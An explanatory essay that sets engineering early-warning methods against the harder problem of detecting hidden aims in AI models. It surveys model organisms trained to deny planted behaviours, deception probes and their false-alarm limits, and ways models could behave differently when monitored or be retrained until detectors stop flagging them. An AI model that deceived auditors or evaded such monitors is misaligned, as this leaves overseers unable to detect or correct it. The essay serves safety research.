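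Designers who follow the American concrete code multiply a member's calculated strength by a safety factor. Bentley's *Strength Reduction Factor for Axial-Flexure* explains that this factor depends on whether the steel or the concrete governs the failure. It is 0.90 if the steel yields well before the concrete crushes, and usually 0.65 if the concrete crushes first. A brittle member therefore needs about 38% more calculated strength to carry the same load. The lower factor is often unavoidable for columns because they mainly resist compression.

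The code also defines how much stretching is enough. StructurePoint, which makes design software, gives the limit in the 2019 edition as 0.003 more than the strain at which the steel yields. In its example, the steel has stretched by about 0.5% when the concrete crushes, nearly two and a half times as much as when the steel yields.

The number of lives this has saved is hard to estimate, because people who see a floor sagging prop it up or move out, and nobody records the collapse that would have followed. The method also works only for failures in bending. A beam can still fail suddenly along a diagonal crack near its support, so designers add other steel to resist that. A false ceiling can hide the cracks, and a violent earthquake can take a beam from its first crack to collapse before anyone can leave.

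### Pipes that leak before they break

A crack in a pipe made of tough steel may grow through the wall and begin to leak while it is still much too short to break the pipe. Nuclear engineers call this leak before break. To rely on it, they have to show that the leak would be large enough to detect while the crack is still small enough to be safe.

American regulators ask for a margin on both the leak rate and the crack length. Engineers imagine a crack that leaks ten times as fast as the slowest leak the plant can detect. If the instruments can detect one gallon a minute, for example, the imagined crack leaks ten gallons a minute. The pipe must be able to survive a crack twice as long as the imagined one. The lead time is how long a real crack takes to grow from a detectable leak to a break, and it must be long enough for operators to shut down the reactor.

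Large breaks in reactor coolant pipes have been too rare for anyone to tell how many the method has prevented. Its clearest measurable benefit is that plants that can rely on leaks for warning can be built with fewer of the heavy restraints that stop a broken pipe from whipping about.

The argument fails if the pipe weakens in some other way. Corrosion can thin a long stretch of wall evenly, so that it bursts without leaking first. In 2004 a pipe carrying hot water at the Mihama nuclear plant in Japan burst after years of thinning and killed five workers. The pipe was outside the reactor's cooling circuit, and staff could have detected the danger only by measuring the thickness of its wall. Regulators therefore don't accept the leak-before-break argument for pipes prone to certain kinds of corrosion or to pressure surges.

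### Counting conflicts instead of crashes

Road engineers can't give a crash a smell, but they can count the occasions when one nearly happened. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. When one car follows another, it is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Engineers film a junction and count how often this time drops below a limit such as 1.5 seconds.

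Traffic engineers count serious conflicts, or near-misses, because crashes at a single junction are too few to learn from. If crashes happen independently, the number in a year typically varies by about the square root of its average. A junction that averages two crashes a year will therefore vary by about 1.4, or 70%, by chance. If it also averages 200 serious conflicts a year, that count will vary by only about 14, or 7%. Recording 200 crashes at the same junction would take a century. In the 100-Car study, near-crashes outnumbered crashes by about nine to one.

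A precise count of conflicts is useful only if it tracks crashes. In 1985 the American researchers Glauz, Bauer and Migletz found that certain kinds of conflict predicted a junction's average crash rate nearly as accurately as its past crashes did. Counting conflicts can take days instead of years, so it was a useful substitute for crash records, but it was no improvement on them where long records existed.

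The link between conflicts and crashes can also change when engineers change the road. A redesign that slows traffic may bring cars closer together more often while making serious injuries rarer. Conflict counts may miss some crashes entirely, such as when a driver falls asleep and hits a tree. A council can use the counts to choose which junction to rebuild, but not to predict a particular crash. Counting does at least avoid relying on each person's own judgment, since people may find a near miss reassuring.

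### Knowing how the harm happens

These methods work because somebody first found out how the harm happens. Engineers have loaded beams until they broke, and a beam in a laboratory fails in much the same way as a beam in an office. They could then find a step that comes early enough and make it easier to notice. Each method also needs someone watching who is willing to act. This can't be taken for granted, since OpenAI missed signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

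Someone worried about a treacherous AI system has much less evidence to work with. Nobody has watched a system behave well for years and then seize power, so nobody knows which steps come first. In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls a related difficulty the lab mice problem. AI systems in 2022 were not capable enough to show the behaviour he most wanted researchers to study, such as deceiving their supervisors. He compared the research to studying human medicine using only mice.

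He suggested creating the fault on purpose. He thought that if AI systems are going to deceive people eventually, it is better for them to do it early, while they have little chance of taking over. For example, developers might train a coding system to write programs that look harmless to an inspector but do something unexpected when they run. He wasn't certain then that training could produce deception at all.

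### Models with a planted fault

Researchers now routinely make "model organisms", AI models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. At first many disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to deny it. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and had it make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour.

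The investigator included the right answer in 35.5% of its attempts when it used ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the models' inner workings did worse than the best tool. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their fault from documents describing it, but made almost no difference with models that had learned it from examples. One tool, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

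These figures are useful for comparing tools, but they are a poor guide to how often an audit would find a fault that nobody had planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools found a quirk still varied greatly with the method. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to find. One tool found a quirk 16% of the time in models that had acquired it by imitating another model's answers, compared with 41% in models that had learned it directly.

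Audits might look better on artificial faults than they would on natural ones, but they might also look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that planting a fault can damage a model, so that it repeats itself or stops explaining its answers. In a set of 19 models, one inspection tool found the fault more easily in those that had kept more of their general ability. Crude training can therefore make a fault either easier or harder to detect, so an auditor can't simply apply a correction to the published success rates.

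A deeper problem is that researchers may plant a different fault from the one they intended. Training a model to say that the sky is green might produce a model that lies, one that believes the claim, or one that repeats the phrase by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of existing models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A lie detector may fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

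Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that lie in ways researchers can confirm. One believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating her words into French. When asked, it denies knowing the user's gender, but its written reasoning shows that it does know. To confirm that a model is lying, though, researchers must already be able to detect the lie somewhere, so they can't use this method to make the model they would most like to test, one that hides its aim completely and whose lies nobody could detect.

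### Reading a model's aims from the inside

Inspecting a model's inner workings has become more urgent because its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards more practical goals (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

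A common tool is a probe, a small statistical program that reads the numbers inside a model and estimates whether, for example, the model is saying something it believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a detector that uses the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. When models had been told to lie, the three detectors scored 81% to 85% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%. On models that had learned to lie through training, they scored between 50% and 65%. A judge that read these models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

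Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better with probes trained on a far larger and more varied set of falsehoods. They tested seven models of the same kinds and one of their own, asking each whether it had a particular hidden goal. On five of the eight, a probe had at least a 90% chance of rating a random false denial as more suspicious than a random true one. On the worst, the chance was 63%. They kept only the clearer cases, in which the written reasoning agreed with the label, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the probes work. Still, they show that part of the earlier failure came from the detectors and could be fixed.

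Their model shows a limit that better probes may not remove. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny this when asked. It behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and only 2% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 47. When a free customer asked, the probe flagged 2% of both false and true denials, a ratio of 1.

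Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this model has the hidden goal. If the auditor poses as a business customer and the probe detects nothing, that estimate should fall to about 1.5%. If the auditor poses as a free customer and the probe detects nothing, the estimate should stay at 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when dealing with free customers. The probe would then have nothing to find, like an investigator following Lear's daughters before the king gave up his throne. Auditors can pose as both kinds of customer, but they can't safely test how the model behaves with real power by giving it that power.

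Even when there is a lie to find, a probe that performs very well on average may be hard to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers replayed the work of AI agents through another model and used a probe to read that model's internal activity. When the alarm was set so that 2% of innocent steps triggered it, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. A company whose agents take a million innocent steps a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day at the first setting. Moving to the second would halve the false alarms but lose two-thirds of the detections. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also warns that probes with nearly perfect scores on standard tests can fail when conditions change.

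Other tools are meant to put a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two extra copies of the model. One copy turns a pattern of activity into a written explanation, and the other is used to rebuild the pattern from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. In a test on a model with a planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, the tool raised an auditor's rate of finding the motive from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so most attempts still failed.

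The explanations can also be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. Anyone can catch such a mistake by checking the text, but a false account of a model's motives is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations.

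Some researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the units in one language model have a single main function. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important advance but doesn't think it means researchers will soon understand models completely. Knowing what each unit does is a start, but researchers would still have to find out which combination of units amounts to an intention to seize power, and they have no confirmed example to compare it with.

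### Why a pipe is easier

A leak detector doesn't affect how fast a crack grows, but an agent may behave differently because it is being monitored, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected a laboratory test.

Looking inside a model should make such evasion harder. Karnofsky thinks an AI system would find it much harder to make its internal workings misleading than to behave deceptively. *Rift* (2026) offers some support. Its researchers had models make up lies, then told them to hide the deception as well, and the lies remained just as easy to detect from the models' internal activity. But an instruction to act natural is a weak test, because it doesn't show what a model could do after long training that rewarded it for going undetected.

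Developers can unintentionally create pressure for a model to hide misconduct. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests. The model then misbehaved less in that test but did no better in separate audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

How developers respond when a detector flags a model affects how strong the evidence is when a model later passes. Suppose that half of all new models have a hidden aim, and that a probe catches 90% of those and never flags the others. If developers discard each model that fails and train a new one independently, the first to pass has about a 9% chance of having a hidden aim. If they instead retrain the same model until the probe stops flagging it, and retraining can achieve this without removing the aim, every model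 will eventually pass. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance of a hidden aim is still 50% unless the retraining happened to remove it.
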